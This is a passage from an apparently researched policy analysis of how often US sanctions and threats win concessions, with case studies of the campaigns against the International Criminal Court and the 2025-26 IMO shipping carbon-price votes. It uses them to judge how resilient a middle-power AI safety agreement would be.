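Some weaker results are also relevant to AI, but they were statistically significant in only about half of the models. Threats worked better when they came from the United States or when the sender also offered rewards. They worked less well against democracies and when the sender threatened to restrict exports. Refusing licences for AI chips would be an export restriction, but the data end long before those chips became important. The result for democracies is uncertain because Caetano and colleagues found that more democratic targets were more likely to comply once sanctions were in place.

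Walentek and colleagues estimated how much the expected cost of sanctions affects whether a threat succeeds. The TIES coders had rated this cost as minor, major or severe, based on news coverage of each threat. Among 280 disputes that ended without sanctions, each step up this scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six. If a threat with a minor cost had a one in four chance of working, a similar threat with a major cost would have about a two in three chance.

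The average rating in Walentek and colleagues implies that at least three quarters of the threats in TIES with a cost estimate would have done only minor harm, so the overall success rates mostly describe mild threats. A threat from Washington to cut a country off from advanced chips or the dollar should be more likely to win a concession, as long as the country believed it.

Close diplomatic ties made less difference. Walentek and colleagues measured them by how many alliances separated the two countries, and found no clear relationship between this distance and the success of threats. But between direct allies, threats worked better than imposed sanctions. This advantage shrank and then reversed as the distance grew. These results fit the selection effect but give little support to Drezner's stronger claim that allies give in to threats more easily than adversaries do.

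The evidence on trade dependence is mixed. Bapat and colleagues measured trade between the two countries as a share of the target's economy and found that it had no clear effect on whether threats succeeded and only a weak positive effect on whether imposed sanctions did. Walentek and colleagues measured it as a share of the target's total trade and found that more dependent countries gave in to threats more often. An estimate of the damage from the particular threat seems to be a better guide than either measure, because governments rarely threaten to stop all trade, and a country may trade a great deal with the United States in goods it could easily buy elsewhere.

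### Lopsided dependence

Total trade also hides how much the coercer depends on the target. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, developed a measure that takes this into account. In simplified form, the power of country A over country B is the average across all sectors of

(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) / *θ*

Here *s*<sub>B</sub> is the share of B's imports in a sector that comes from A, and *s*<sub>A</sub> is the share of A's imports in that sector that comes from B. The trade elasticity *θ* is higher when buyers can easily switch suppliers. Suppose B gets 60 percent of its imported chemicals from A, while A gets 10 percent from B. The difference is 0.5, so the sector adds 0.25 to the total before averaging if *θ* is 2, but only 0.1 if *θ* is 5. Taiwan has a lot of power by this measure, despite its small size, because it dominates semiconductors.

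Liu and Yang compared this measure with records of 19 million events between pairs of governments from 2001 to 2021. The events include offers to negotiate, appeals for economic cooperation and military threats, and most don't involve trade. When the imbalance between two countries rose by one standard deviation, a common yardstick for a sizeable change, their dealings increased the following year by 38 percent on average and 19 percent at the median. The effect was stronger in sectors where buyers can't easily switch, such as chemicals and medical instruments.

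Governments that deal with each other more might also trade more, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Liu and Yang predicted each imbalance from what the importing country bought before 2000 and how much the exporter's sales to the rest of the world grew afterward. Relations between the two countries are very unlikely to have caused that growth. The predicted imbalances still led to more contact.

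Liu and Yang find that lopsided trade dependence draws governments into more dealings with each other, but they say they can't assess the outcomes because they don't know what would have happened without the negotiations. Their study therefore doesn't show which government gives way. It also covers only trade in goods, so it leaves out the dollar, security guarantees and access to AI models.

An earlier draft, Liu and Yang (2024), gives some idea of which countries are most exposed, though it uses a simpler measure that ignores how easily buyers can switch. American power is high over Japan, Australia and much of the Americas. Chinese power is high over neighbours such as India and Vietnam, and over parts of East Africa and South America. Countries that are more exposed to one great power tend to be slightly less exposed to the other. Either power would therefore find it somewhat harder to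 use trade alone to break an agreement with members from both groups.

Governments also try to reduce their exposure. Liu and Yang studied close elections that brought a new party to power and changed a country's relations with others. When relations with another country got worse, that country's government shifted the balance of dependence in its own favour, mostly by importing less from the country that had held the election. This is some evidence that governments protect themselves as Clayton and colleagues predict.

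### Which success rate applies to AI agreements

We can learn little about Chinese pressure from these rates, and the case histories are better evidence. The Global Sanctions Database leaves out informal boycotts, which Felbermayr and colleagues say China has often used and which state media often start. TIES might include some of them, but Morgan and Bapat, who run the project, say it still ends in 2005. Much of China's growth as a trading power came later, and China isn't among the five countries that used sanctions most in TIES.

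For American pressure, TIES is closer to the situation of middle powers than the Global Sanctions Database is. The most prominent American targets in the Global Sanctions Database include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, whose governments had far worse relations with Washington than Japan or Britain does. In TIES, the most frequent targets apart from the United States itself are Japan, South Korea, China and the EU. Of the 1,058 TIES cases in which Walentek and colleagues could measure diplomatic ties, about two thirds were between formal allies, although their definition includes non-aggression pacts.

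The demands in TIES are a worse match. Almost half of its cases are purely trade disputes, and it has no category for demands to leave or weaken a treaty. The main exceptions are 71 cases from the American campaign for immunity from the International Criminal Court. A government could find it harder to give up a safety agreement than to lower a trade barrier, or easier if few voters had heard of the agreement.

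Threats may also work less well today than they did when most of these cases took place. Since the 1990s, large countries have become more likely to impose sanctions on much smaller ones. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that smaller countries used to give in to threats, but can now resist more often because they have other trading partners. They infer this indirectly, from who imposes sanctions on whom.

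With these reservations, the best starting point for estimating how often American pressure on one middle power succeeds is the TIES rate that includes settlements, 41 to 56 percent. Drezner's disputes over trade, labour and environmental rules are closer to a dispute over the EU's AI Act, and they suggest a similar or slightly higher rate, between 42 and 67 percent. A reasonable first guess is therefore that a middle power has about a one in two chance of making *some* concession over the course of the dispute. The chance should be higher if the threatened harm is severe, and lower if the harm is minor and the United States is acting alone.

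This rate is for one government, and it can't simply be multiplied across the members of an agreement. If ten members each had an even chance of conceding, five would concede on average, but each member's decision would depend partly on what the others did.

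## A near-universal test: the United States campaign against the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when national courts can't or won't. It was established in July 2002 under the Rome Statute, a treaty the United States had voted against in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court (ICC)*, the United States objected mainly because the court might prosecute American soldiers and officials even though the country had not joined. The court can take up crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the nationality of the accused.

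A safety agreement among middle powers would invite much the same complaint, because its rules would apply without Washington's consent to American companies operating in member countries. The EU's AI Act already does this. In that respect, the campaign against the ICC is a closer parallel than most disputes in the sanctions databases, which are usually about what the target does to its own trade, citizens or neighbours.

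### One demand to every government

Starting in 2002, the George W. Bush administration asked other governments to promise not to surrender any American to the court without US consent. These promises are called bilateral immunity agreements, or Article 98 agreements, after the clause of the Rome Statute that the administration said allowed them. A member of the court could sign one and remain a member.

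The Bush administration made the same demand of nearly every government, not just those it expected to give in, which reduces the selection effect. Early concessions also usually produced a signed agreement, so they stayed on record. Even TIES has fewer cases from the campaign than there were governments that signed.

Because the United States had asked all countries to sign, Nooruddin and Payton (2010), in *Dynamics of influence in international politics*, could build a dataset from the full list of countries. They recorded which ones signed, how quickly, and whether the United States punished those that refused. They then tested whether shared interests, economic and security dependence, or domestic politics explained the differences.

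Some selection bias remains, because a few governments asked Washington not to reveal their agreements and others may have stayed out of the court to avoid the argument. More importantly, nearly every government received the request, but the threat behind it applied only to some.

### The penalties

The legal basis for the threat was the *American Servicemembers' Protection Act of 2002*, which Bush signed that August. From 1 July 2003, it banned military aid to members of the court that had no immunity agreement. The aid consisted mainly of training for foreign officers and grants to buy American weapons. In late 2004 Congress added the Nethercutt amendment, which also cut off Economic Support Funds, a programme of economic aid to countries of strategic interest.

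Both laws exempted NATO countries and those with the legal status of "major non-NATO ally", including Australia, Japan and South Korea. The president could also waive the penalties for any country if he thought the aid served the national interest.

Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia could therefore refuse without losing anything under these laws. They are among the countries most likely to lead a demanding AI agreement, so the campaign offers little evidence on how such countries behave when they are threatened.

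### Who signed

Angola became the hundredth country to sign on 2 May 2005. *The Power of the Weak State* (Cotton 2005), a master's thesis on how African governments responded, reports that 45 governments had publicly refused by July of that year. So more than two thirds of the governments known to have taken a position had given the United States what it asked for.

That figure makes the campaign look more successful than it was, because many of the signatories had never joined the court. They had no obligation to surrender anyone to it and no aid at risk under the 2002 Act. Of the 47 sub-Saharan African countries Cotton lists, 32 had signed, but 13 of those were not members. Among the 27 African members, 19 had signed and 8 had refused.

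Washington had less success in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007) lists 22 members of the court in the region. Nine had an immunity agreement in force. Twelve had none and became subject to the aid cuts: Mexico, Costa Rica, Brazil, Peru, Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia (which had signed an agreement but never ratified it), Uruguay, Paraguay, Trinidad and Tobago, Barbados, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. Argentina also refused, but was exempt as a major non-NATO ally.

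Excluding Argentina, 28 of the 48 members (58 percent) that faced the penalties in these two regions gave in. This is close to the even chance that the sanctions statistics suggest. The 58 percent figure doesn't cover Asia, the Pacific or eastern Europe, and its African portion counts signatures, some of which may never have taken legal effect. Cotton could confirm that the agreement had entered into force for only 8 of the 19 African members that signed.

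Larger countries were more likely to refuse. Colombia was the only big Latin American economy to conclude an agreement, and the other eight members that did so were smaller countries such as Belize, Honduras and Panama. Nigeria signed, but Brazil, Kenya, Peru and South Africa refused. Those four countries now count as AI middle powers in the study by Schwab and colleagues.

Nooruddin and Payton found a similar pattern worldwide. Their results support the view that a country's power relative to the United States and its dependence on the United States affect whether it gives in. Alliances and security ties mattered less than earlier research had suggested. This agrees with the weak results for alliances in the TIES data and is further evidence against Drezner's claim that allies yield more easily than adversaries. But many of the closest American allies were exempt and had no reason to fear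 the penalties, so their refusals don't show how allies respond to a serious threat.

Power and dependence can't explain why Benin, Lesotho, Mali and Niger refused. Cotton considered four possible reasons for the eight African refusals: loyalty to regional organisations, pressure from campaign groups at home, a legal view that signing would breach the Rome Statute, and resentment of an infringement on sovereignty. Cotton concludes that these governments drew on institutions inside and outside their countries to withstand US pressure. The case studies concentrate on governments that refused, so they are more useful for describing how weak states resist than for predicting which weak states will.

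### Whether refusing was merely cheap

The sums were small. In the fiscal year before the ban, the twelve Latin American and Caribbean countries together received about $4.65 million in military training for 771 officers and civilian officials. The Congressional Research Service puts the cuts in weapons grants at $4.4 million in 2005 and $3 million in 2006. Economic Support Funds were the larger part, at least $42.6 million in 2004, including $11.4 million for Mexico (about 11 cents per inhabitant) and $10.5 million for Ecuador.

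Mexico refused and also joined the court in October 2005, as its hundredth member, when both sets of penalties were already in force. A government spokesman said it would support the court "whatever the cost", but the government knew roughly what the cost would be, and it was tiny. Mexico's decision is therefore very weak evidence of what it would do if the United States threatened tariffs on its cars or refused to sell it AI chips.

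Some countries had more at stake than the regional totals imply, so low cost is not the whole explanation. The cuts were severe for the armed forces of Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Mali and Niger refused even though the American military was training their soldiers under a separate programme in the Sahel.

Because the sums were small, we should also be cautious about what we infer from the governments that gave in. The American budget proposal for 2006 included $24 million in weapons grants and $11 million in training for all of sub-Saharan Africa, yet most African members of the court signed. Some probably wanted American goodwill for other reasons. But the concession was also small, since few of these governments expected ever to have an American war crimes suspect in custody. In the exit model's terms, both the threatened harm *c* and the value given up *v* were close to zero. Such a case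 can show that a mild threat is enough to win a minor concession from many states, but not what happens when the threat and the concession are both large, as they would be in a dispute over inspecting data centres.

The penalties didn't last because they also hurt the United States. Officers from the punished countries stopped coming to American academies, and witnesses told Congress that those countries might turn to China, Russia or Venezuela for training instead. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared penalising important military partners to "shooting ourselves in the foot". The general in charge of American forces in Latin America complained to the Senate about losing contact with the region's future leaders, and the Defense Department favoured separating military training from the dispute.

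In October 2006 Bush waived the training ban for 21 countries, and two weeks later he signed a law that ended it. In November he restored economic aid to 14 countries, including Mexico, Bolivia and Kenya. Congress repealed the rest of the military aid ban in 2008. Governments that had held out for about three years got much of their aid back without signing anything.

Middle powers can take some encouragement from this, but only where a punishment noticeably hurts the country imposing it. American chip companies and other influential groups would oppose cutting off chip exports, but hardly any would oppose a visa ban on a few officials.

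### A side deal is not an exit

No country left the court during the Bush campaign. Membership grew from just over 60 in April 2002 to 104 in March 2007, while about 100 governments signed agreements not to hand over Americans. Members that signed these agreements still paid their share of the court's budget and could still arrest anyone else the court wanted.

Even so, signing was a form of defection, because the member agreed in advance not to apply part of the treaty to one country's citizens. The damage to the court was limited because its early investigations, in Congo, Uganda and Darfur, didn't depend on arresting Americans. A promise never to inspect American companies would damage an AI agreement far more. Washington found this kind of exemption the easiest concession to obtain in 2002, and no other concession would do as much harm to an AI agreement.

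The United States had less lasting success when it asked a group of states for immunity. In June 2002 it threatened to veto the UN peacekeeping mission in Bosnia unless the Security Council protected Americans from the court. The Council agreed to defer for one year any prosecution of peacekeepers from countries outside the court, and renewed the deferral once. In the summer of 2004 the Bush administration dropped its request for another renewal because of opposition. It kept collecting signatures from individual governments for at least another year. This fits the theory that a great power does better by dealing with states one at a time. But the Security Council has only fifteen members, and the United States could threaten to end a mission that many of them valued.

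### The call to leave

The second campaign first targeted individuals. In February 2025 President Trump issued an order allowing sanctions on court officials in response to arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, and to an earlier investigation of American troops in Afghanistan. On 18 August 2026 the US government also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer from Senegal (Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026)).

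By then the United States wanted more than immunity. On 13 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the court. CNN reported that American ambassadors and senior officials had begun telephoning member governments to ask them to withdraw and stop funding it. On 22 September Trump publicly called on all members to leave, according to Anderson (2026), in *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*. Like the demand for immunity, this one was put to every member, but it was much bigger.

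The new campaign also targets countries that the 2002 Act exempted. The Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail* (2026) describes six measures the State Department was considering, including pressure on states that work with the American military or "enjoy the benefits of the U.S. security umbrella". That would cover most of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

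Five countries announced withdrawals from the court in the year or so before September 2026, and a State Department spokesman welcomed all five. Quell (2026) gives their reasons in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, and American pressure clearly played a part in only one of the withdrawals.

Chad's decision to leave the court is the exit most directly linked to the campaign. Its foreign minister said that an American official had phoned on 23 July and asked the country to reconsider its membership. Four days later Chad announced that it would leave. Neither government has disclosed a threat, so Chad may have been doing a favour rather than responding to coercion.

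Venezuela is harder to judge. It gave notice on 24 July, eleven days after Rubio's announcement, and accused the court of bias against Latin America and Africa. American forces had captured its former president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the government was in talks backed by Washington. But the court had been investigating Venezuelan officials since 2021, and the National Assembly had voted to leave in December 2025, before the capture (Xinhua's *Venezuela announces withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026)). The government had its own reason to leave, and American pressure may at most have affected the timing.

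Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their withdrawals in 2025, before Rubio's campaign. Their military rulers accused the court of selective justice and called it a tool of neocolonial repression. All three have moved closer to Russia, whose president is wanted by the court. Critics quoted by Quell think the juntas mainly wanted to avoid prosecution themselves. Burundi and the Philippines had a similar motive when they left in 2017 and 2019, as both were under investigation.

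Mali and Niger had refused to sign immunity agreements in 2005, under different governments. Hungary changed in the other direction. It announced in 2025 that it would quit, but after an election its new parliament voted to stay. A country's record of resisting pressure may therefore be a poor guide to what its next government will do. Under the Rome Statute, a withdrawal takes effect one year after notice, and a notice period that long can give voters time to reverse the decision.

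As of mid-September 2026, no treaty ally of the United States had announced that it would leave the court in response to the campaign. Far fewer members have agreed to leave than signed immunity agreements twenty years ago, as one would expect if leaving is a bigger concession than signing a side deal. But only two months have passed, and the Bush administration took nearly three years to collect its hundred signatures.

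### Punishing the institution

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the court itself, again citing its jurisdiction over Americans (Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026)). Companies and banks have until April 2027 to wind down their dealings with the court, and some services are exempt.

Listing a person or organisation freezes any assets in the United States and, in practice, cuts the target off from the American financial system. Nearly every international bank has close ties to that system, as The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer* explains. Under the order, foreigners who help the target also risk secondary sanctions. A Dutch bank can therefore have to choose between one client in The Hague and its access to dollars, even though the Netherlands supports the court.

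The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) reports that the coalition has already documented European service providers being more cautious than the rules require. It warns that banks, insurers and technology companies may drop the court before the six months are over, and that in the worst case the court might be unable to operate at all. The coalition campaigns for the court, and the letter doesn't name or count the companies, so the extent of the problem is uncertain.

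A great power can thus cripple an agreement without persuading any member to leave. Just Security's *Rubio Wants Help Dismantling ICC* points out that the United States does not, in practice, need other countries' support to impose these sanctions. An AI agreement with its own inspectorate would be vulnerable in the same way, because the inspectorate would need bank accounts, insurance and cloud services, and its staff would probably want to travel to the United States. The sanctions would fall on employees and suppliers, who have much less reason to endure them than the state punished in the exit model, which can weigh the punishment against the value of membership.

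American courts may offer some relief, but they haven't been reliable. Three ICC judges sued the US government in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch and other groups filed their own case in August. In a related case, a judge ordered the government in May to take the UN expert Francesca Albanese off its sanctions list. An appeals court suspended the order nine days later, and the government soon relisted her, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*.

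European governments have condemned the sanctions, but they have been slower to do anything that might provoke Washington. The obvious legal tool is the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU has listed. Belgium, France, Spain and Slovenia had called for its use before the United States sanctioned the whole court. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, argues that the Commission should activate the statute before the six months run out. But on 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort, and the Commission would not give a date for activating it (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026). The statute might not achieve much, since it did little to keep European companies in Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018.

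The members have at least stayed united. They moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because American sanctions and visa limits would have kept some participants away. On 7 December all 125 members approved a resolution on the terms for diplomatic contacts with the United States, hoping to soften or delay the sanctions (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). The Hague Insider (2026), in *After the ICC Assembly*, describes a new contact group in which the Netherlands has a central role, and doubts whether the strategy will work.

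Group negotiation also lets the United States demand a concession from every member of the court at once. Middle East Eye quotes an American official telling an earlier meeting of the members that every investigation and warrant against the United States and Israel must end. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court has urged the EU not to bargain over the court's jurisdiction. If the members agreed to exempt citizens of countries outside the court, the United States would gain in one negotiation the immunity it once sought from each government separately.

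## Recorded votes: the shipping carbon price, 2025 to 2026

The ICC's treaty already bound its members when the United States began collecting promises of immunity. In 2025 the Trump administration helped stop a different agreement, a global price on greenhouse gas emissions from ships, before it bound anyone. Governments voted on it twice in six months, once before the main American threats and once after, so the two votes show which governments changed position.

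### What the members approved

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states, regulates international shipping. Ships produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the members unanimously agreed to bring shipping emissions to net zero by about 2050. The Net-Zero Framework was their plan to enforce that target by amending MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships.

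Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, explains how the price would work. Each ship would face two limits on its emissions per unit of energy. In 2028 the easier limit would be 4 percent below the level of ordinary shipping fuel and the harder one 17 percent below. By 2035 they would tighten to 30 and 43 percent. Owners would pay $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits. For emissions above the easier limit, they would pay $380 a tonne or buy spare credits from cleaner ships. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the price to raise $11–12 billion a year at first, for a fund to reward clean fuels and help poorer countries.

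The plan was already a compromise. More than 60 countries, led by Pacific islands, had wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had preferred tradable credits, and Singapore proposed a version that both camps might accept. The American delegation walked out midweek and urged others to follow, with little effect. On 11 April 2025 Saudi Arabia called for a vote and lost it by 63 to 16, with 25 abstentions.

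### The American case and the threats

That August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues set out the US government's objections in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. They called the framework a global carbon tax on Americans "levied by an unaccountable UN organization". They argued that it would charge ships for failing to meet standards nobody could meet, because the required fuels were expensive and not available at global scale. They said that even small vessels would owe millions of dollars, and that consumers would pay more for energy, transport and cruises. They also said that the framework would help China and exclude fuels in which American industry leads, such as liquefied natural gas (LNG) and biofuels.

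Parts of this were fair. The framework would have raised the cost of American trade whether or not Washington agreed to it, and a UN study for the IMO found that every option under discussion would make shipping more expensive and slightly reduce global output. The complaint about gas was overstated. According to Sea and Job, the framework would have allowed fossil LNG at first and penalised it increasingly during the 2030s. The claim about China is hard to reconcile with China's later vote with the United States for delay.

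The August statement warned other members that Washington would "not hesitate to retaliate". The threats became more specific before the October meeting. Bloomberg's *Trump Is Strong-Arming the World to Keep It Using Fossil Fuels* (2025) describes a months-long campaign in which American officials threatened tariffs, levies and visa restrictions. Climate Home News (2025) reports that they also threatened to make it harder and more expensive for supporters' ships to use American ports, and to take measures against individual officials. The day before the vote, Trump urged countries to reject what he called a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping".

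The exit model includes only losses to the country. A delegate who might lose a visa also risks a personal loss, and frightening one official takes a much smaller threat than damaging a national economy. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* reports that delegates from many developing countries called the pressure on their capitals "bullying" and "unprecedented".

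### Tacit acceptance

The IMO normally brings this kind of amendment into force by tacit acceptance. Once members adopt it, it takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object in writing, so a government that does nothing counts as accepting it. Riviera's *IMO breaks with convention to advance global net-zero framework* put the shipping rules' expected entry into force at 16 months after adoption. During that period, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can still overturn an amendment by objecting, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

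The United States and Saudi Arabia wanted to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance. The rules would then take effect only after enough governments had notified the IMO that they accepted the amendment, so a government that did nothing would in effect be helping the opponents.

This change would have made coercion much easier. Under explicit acceptance, Washington would only have to persuade governments not to complete the paperwork for accepting the amendment, whereas under tacit acceptance it would have to persuade them to object openly before a deadline. Ministers could blame the unfinished paperwork on a crowded parliamentary timetable. There might also be no deadline, so the pressure could continue for years. Explicit acceptance would be hardest on developing countries, which often have few officials to take a treaty amendment through their domestic procedures.

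### The two votes compared

The October meeting opened with a dispute over its agenda, and members then argued for two days over the adoption procedure. On the last day, 17 October, Brazil asked for a vote on the framework. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* reports that the IMO's lawyers ruled that a procedural motion must come first. The Saudi motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, and the members never voted on the framework.

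| | April 2025: approve the framework? | October 2025: adjourn for a year? |
|---|---|---|
| China, India | Yes | Yes |
| Liberia, Panama, Bahamas | Yes | Yes |
| Colombia, Kenya | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea | Yes | Abstained |
| Greece, Cyprus | Yes | Abstained |
| Brazil, Denmark | Yes | No |
| Pacific island states | Mostly abstained | Mostly no |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes |
| United States | Had left the talks | Yes |

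Most other European countries also voted against the delay, as did Chile and Mexico. The Pacific states had abstained in April because they thought the framework too weak, but in October they defended it because the alternative was no framework.

At least 14 of the 63 governments that approved the framework in April didn't vote against delaying it in October. The true number is higher, since some of the 49 votes against delay came from Pacific states that weren't among the 63. About 104 governments recorded a position in April and 127 did in October, so part of the majority for delay may have come from states that hadn't recorded one in April.

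Unlike the aid cuts over the ICC in 2003, these threats covered America's richest allies. Most of Europe resisted them, but Japan and South Korea didn't, although they abstained rather than voting for the delay. Mexico voted against the delay despite depending heavily on the American market. This makes its refusal more impressive than its stand over the ICC, when it risked only a small amount of aid.

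Adopting an amendment to MARPOL takes two thirds of the votes cast, so supporters need at least two yes votes for every no. Persuading two supporters to abstain therefore hurts as much as finding one new opponent. If all 49 governments that opposed the delay had then voted for the framework, 25 votes against would have defeated it. The opponents already had the 16 votes from April and that of the United States, so they needed eight more. Supporters who abstain can also still say that they never voted against climate action.

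### What changed the votes

UCL researchers who followed the talks closely first took the changed positions as evidence that the American threats had worked (India Shipping News, *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*). After another week of meetings, they still called American and Saudi pressure central, but said it was difficult to separate the causes of the shift since April (India Shipping News, *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*).

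Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had their own interests, as oil producers, in opposing the framework, and would have fought it without Washington's help. Those interests can't explain why other governments changed their minds, because they were the same in April, when the three countries voted against the framework and lost heavily. Saudi diplomats may have lobbied harder after that vote, and their motion gave hesitant governments something easier to support than outright rejection.

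Shipowners' interests probably mattered for Greece and Cyprus. Proto Thema's *The background on Greece's stance at the IMO* reports that the Greek government objected to the timetable, the penalties and the treatment of LNG. Malta had planned to join Greece and Cyprus but pulled out. But Greece also had a large fleet in April. Its shipping minister had since met senior American officials in Washington, and he advised the prime minister that the framework would harm Greek geopolitical interests as well as trade, which suggests that Greece was worried about more than fuel prices.

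For countries such as Liberia and Panama, which earn money by registering foreign-owned ships, the commercial motive is almost impossible to separate from the threat, because an American port fee on ships flying their flags would give owners a reason to register elsewhere. But the industry as a whole did not want the framework to fail. Eight days before the vote, major shipping groups warned in a statement quoted by Canary Media that separate regional rules could raise costs without cutting emissions.

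Some governments may have had honest doubts about the text, which negotiators had finished on the last day of the April meeting. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* discusses several problems, including the supply of new fuels and the burden on small carriers and little-used trade routes. A government could have become less enthusiastic after studying the text for six months, even without any US pressure.

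The two votes were also on different questions, since a government could approve of the framework and still want another year. Seas At Risk stresses that governments that voted for delay or abstained didn't necessarily oppose the framework. Some supporters also doubted that they could win the adoption vote by a convincing margin, according to The Maritime Executive, and a clear defeat might have been worse than a postponement. Many of the governments that had been negative in October were negotiating the details constructively a week later. In April 2026, 39 countries, including some that had voted for the delay or abstained, joined talks on how to collect and distribute the carbon price revenue. Only four refused outright to discuss carbon pricing, Sea and Job reported.

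China's vote supports this explanation. China is the country least likely to have given in to an American visa threat, and Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) still included it among the framework's supporters more than a year later.

But a government that liked the framework and feared the punishment would also be likely to vote for delay. The difference between the questions therefore explains how governments could change their votes so easily, but not why they wanted to. Given their timing and the delegates' complaints, the threats probably swayed a good number of governments. The motion would have failed if four of the 57 governments that voted for delay had voted against it. The record doesn't allow a more precise estimate of how many Washington coerced, and that number may differ from the number that changed position.

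### From delay to a weaker text

Support recovered in the spring. At the committee's session in April and May 2026, 59 states accepted the original framework as the basis for further work, according to the UCL count in WorldPorts' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. Five of them had voted for the delay in October, and ten had abstained or taken no position. Two states moved the other way, and eleven of the 49 that had opposed the delay took no position this time. These figures account for only 51 of the 59 supporters, so they are best treated as approximate. UCL doesn't name the states that returned, but reported momentum in Africa, the Caribbean and the EU.

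The rival proposals did badly. Twenty-four states supported one from Argentina and its partners, which had a fuel standard but no carbon price, and seven supported Japan's. Yet the US State Department described the same session as "a total collapse in support" for the framework. *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026) based this claim on tonnage, not the number of states: the governments offering alternatives, including Japan, Panama, Argentina and Liberia, represented more than 30 percent of the world's fleet. The claim was exaggerated, but tonnage matters because those governments already had well over half of the tonnage they would need to overturn the framework by written objection.

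The count of states also leaves it uncertain whether the framework would have passed. It had a clear majority, but under the two-thirds rule, 59 yes votes could have overcome at most 29 noes. The two alternatives had up to 31 supporters between them, and many members hadn't declared a preference.

IMO members had reserved 4 December 2026 for the adoption vote, but they didn't hold it. A working group had just ended without an agreed text, and several delegations were arguing that MARPOL's rules on air pollution didn't permit mandatory payments (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026)). The IMO gave the day to its regular committee instead. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the core design and a handful prevented progress. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio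 Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote would make it harder to agree on the detailed rules and certification needed later.

The committee approved an outline for a weaker package. According to Carbon Brief, it replaces the two limits with a single one that would split in two at a later date, and it leaves the targets open. It also includes a proposal from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, under which owners who miss their targets could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on those investments. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States went further and proposed a purely voluntary reward scheme that would include LNG.

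Negotiations in April 2027 will start from this outline, not from the framework that 63 governments approved. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) gives 2029 as the new date for entry into force, two years later than planned. Tuvalu and other Pacific states are considering going to international courts, and they may still get a carbon price because the outline isn't final. So far, though, the opponents have won two delays and a weaker starting point without persuading any state to leave the IMO. Because there was no adoption vote, the United States never had to decide whether to punish the framework's supporters.

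### The gap before an AI agreement takes effect

The shipping rules were due to enter into force nearly two years after the April vote, but they were stopped within six months. Although governments had revealed their positions, none was yet bound, so they could back away without breaking a promise.

In the exit model, this makes a threat unusually effective. The state in the earlier example, threatened with a harm of 10, left once the chance of punishment passed 0.3. If it loses only 0.2 from a year's delay and faces no penalty for voting to postpone, it will vote to postpone once the chance passes 0.02. Each delay therefore seems minor, even if several together would destroy most of the agreement's value.

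Middle powers would shorten the period in which they are exposed to pressure if they adopted an AI text at the meeting that agreed it. They would still have to bring it into force, and they would start from a worse position than the IMO did, because tacit acceptance works for amendments to a convention that states have already joined. A new treaty normally needs each government to ratify it, as Washington wanted for the shipping rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention received only one ratification in its first two years, even without a campaign against it. Tacit acceptance could help later, for example when members want to lower the compute threshold above which they inspect a training run.

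The United States and Saudi Arabia could use the IMO's procedures because they are members. Middle powers would have an important advantage if they negotiated an AI agreement among themselves. A hostile great power could still call their governments to pressure them, but it couldn't move to adjourn the meeting. However, the agreement wouldn't directly bind the excluded power.

Delay would probably harm an AI agreement more than it harms the shipping rules. Large ships last about 25 years, so a fuel standard designed in 2025 will still make sense in 2029. A list of dangerous capabilities or a compute threshold may be out of date after a two-year postponement, and members might then have to renegotiate the agreement's main technical terms while the great power is still threatening them.

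## Case histories: agreements under United States pressure

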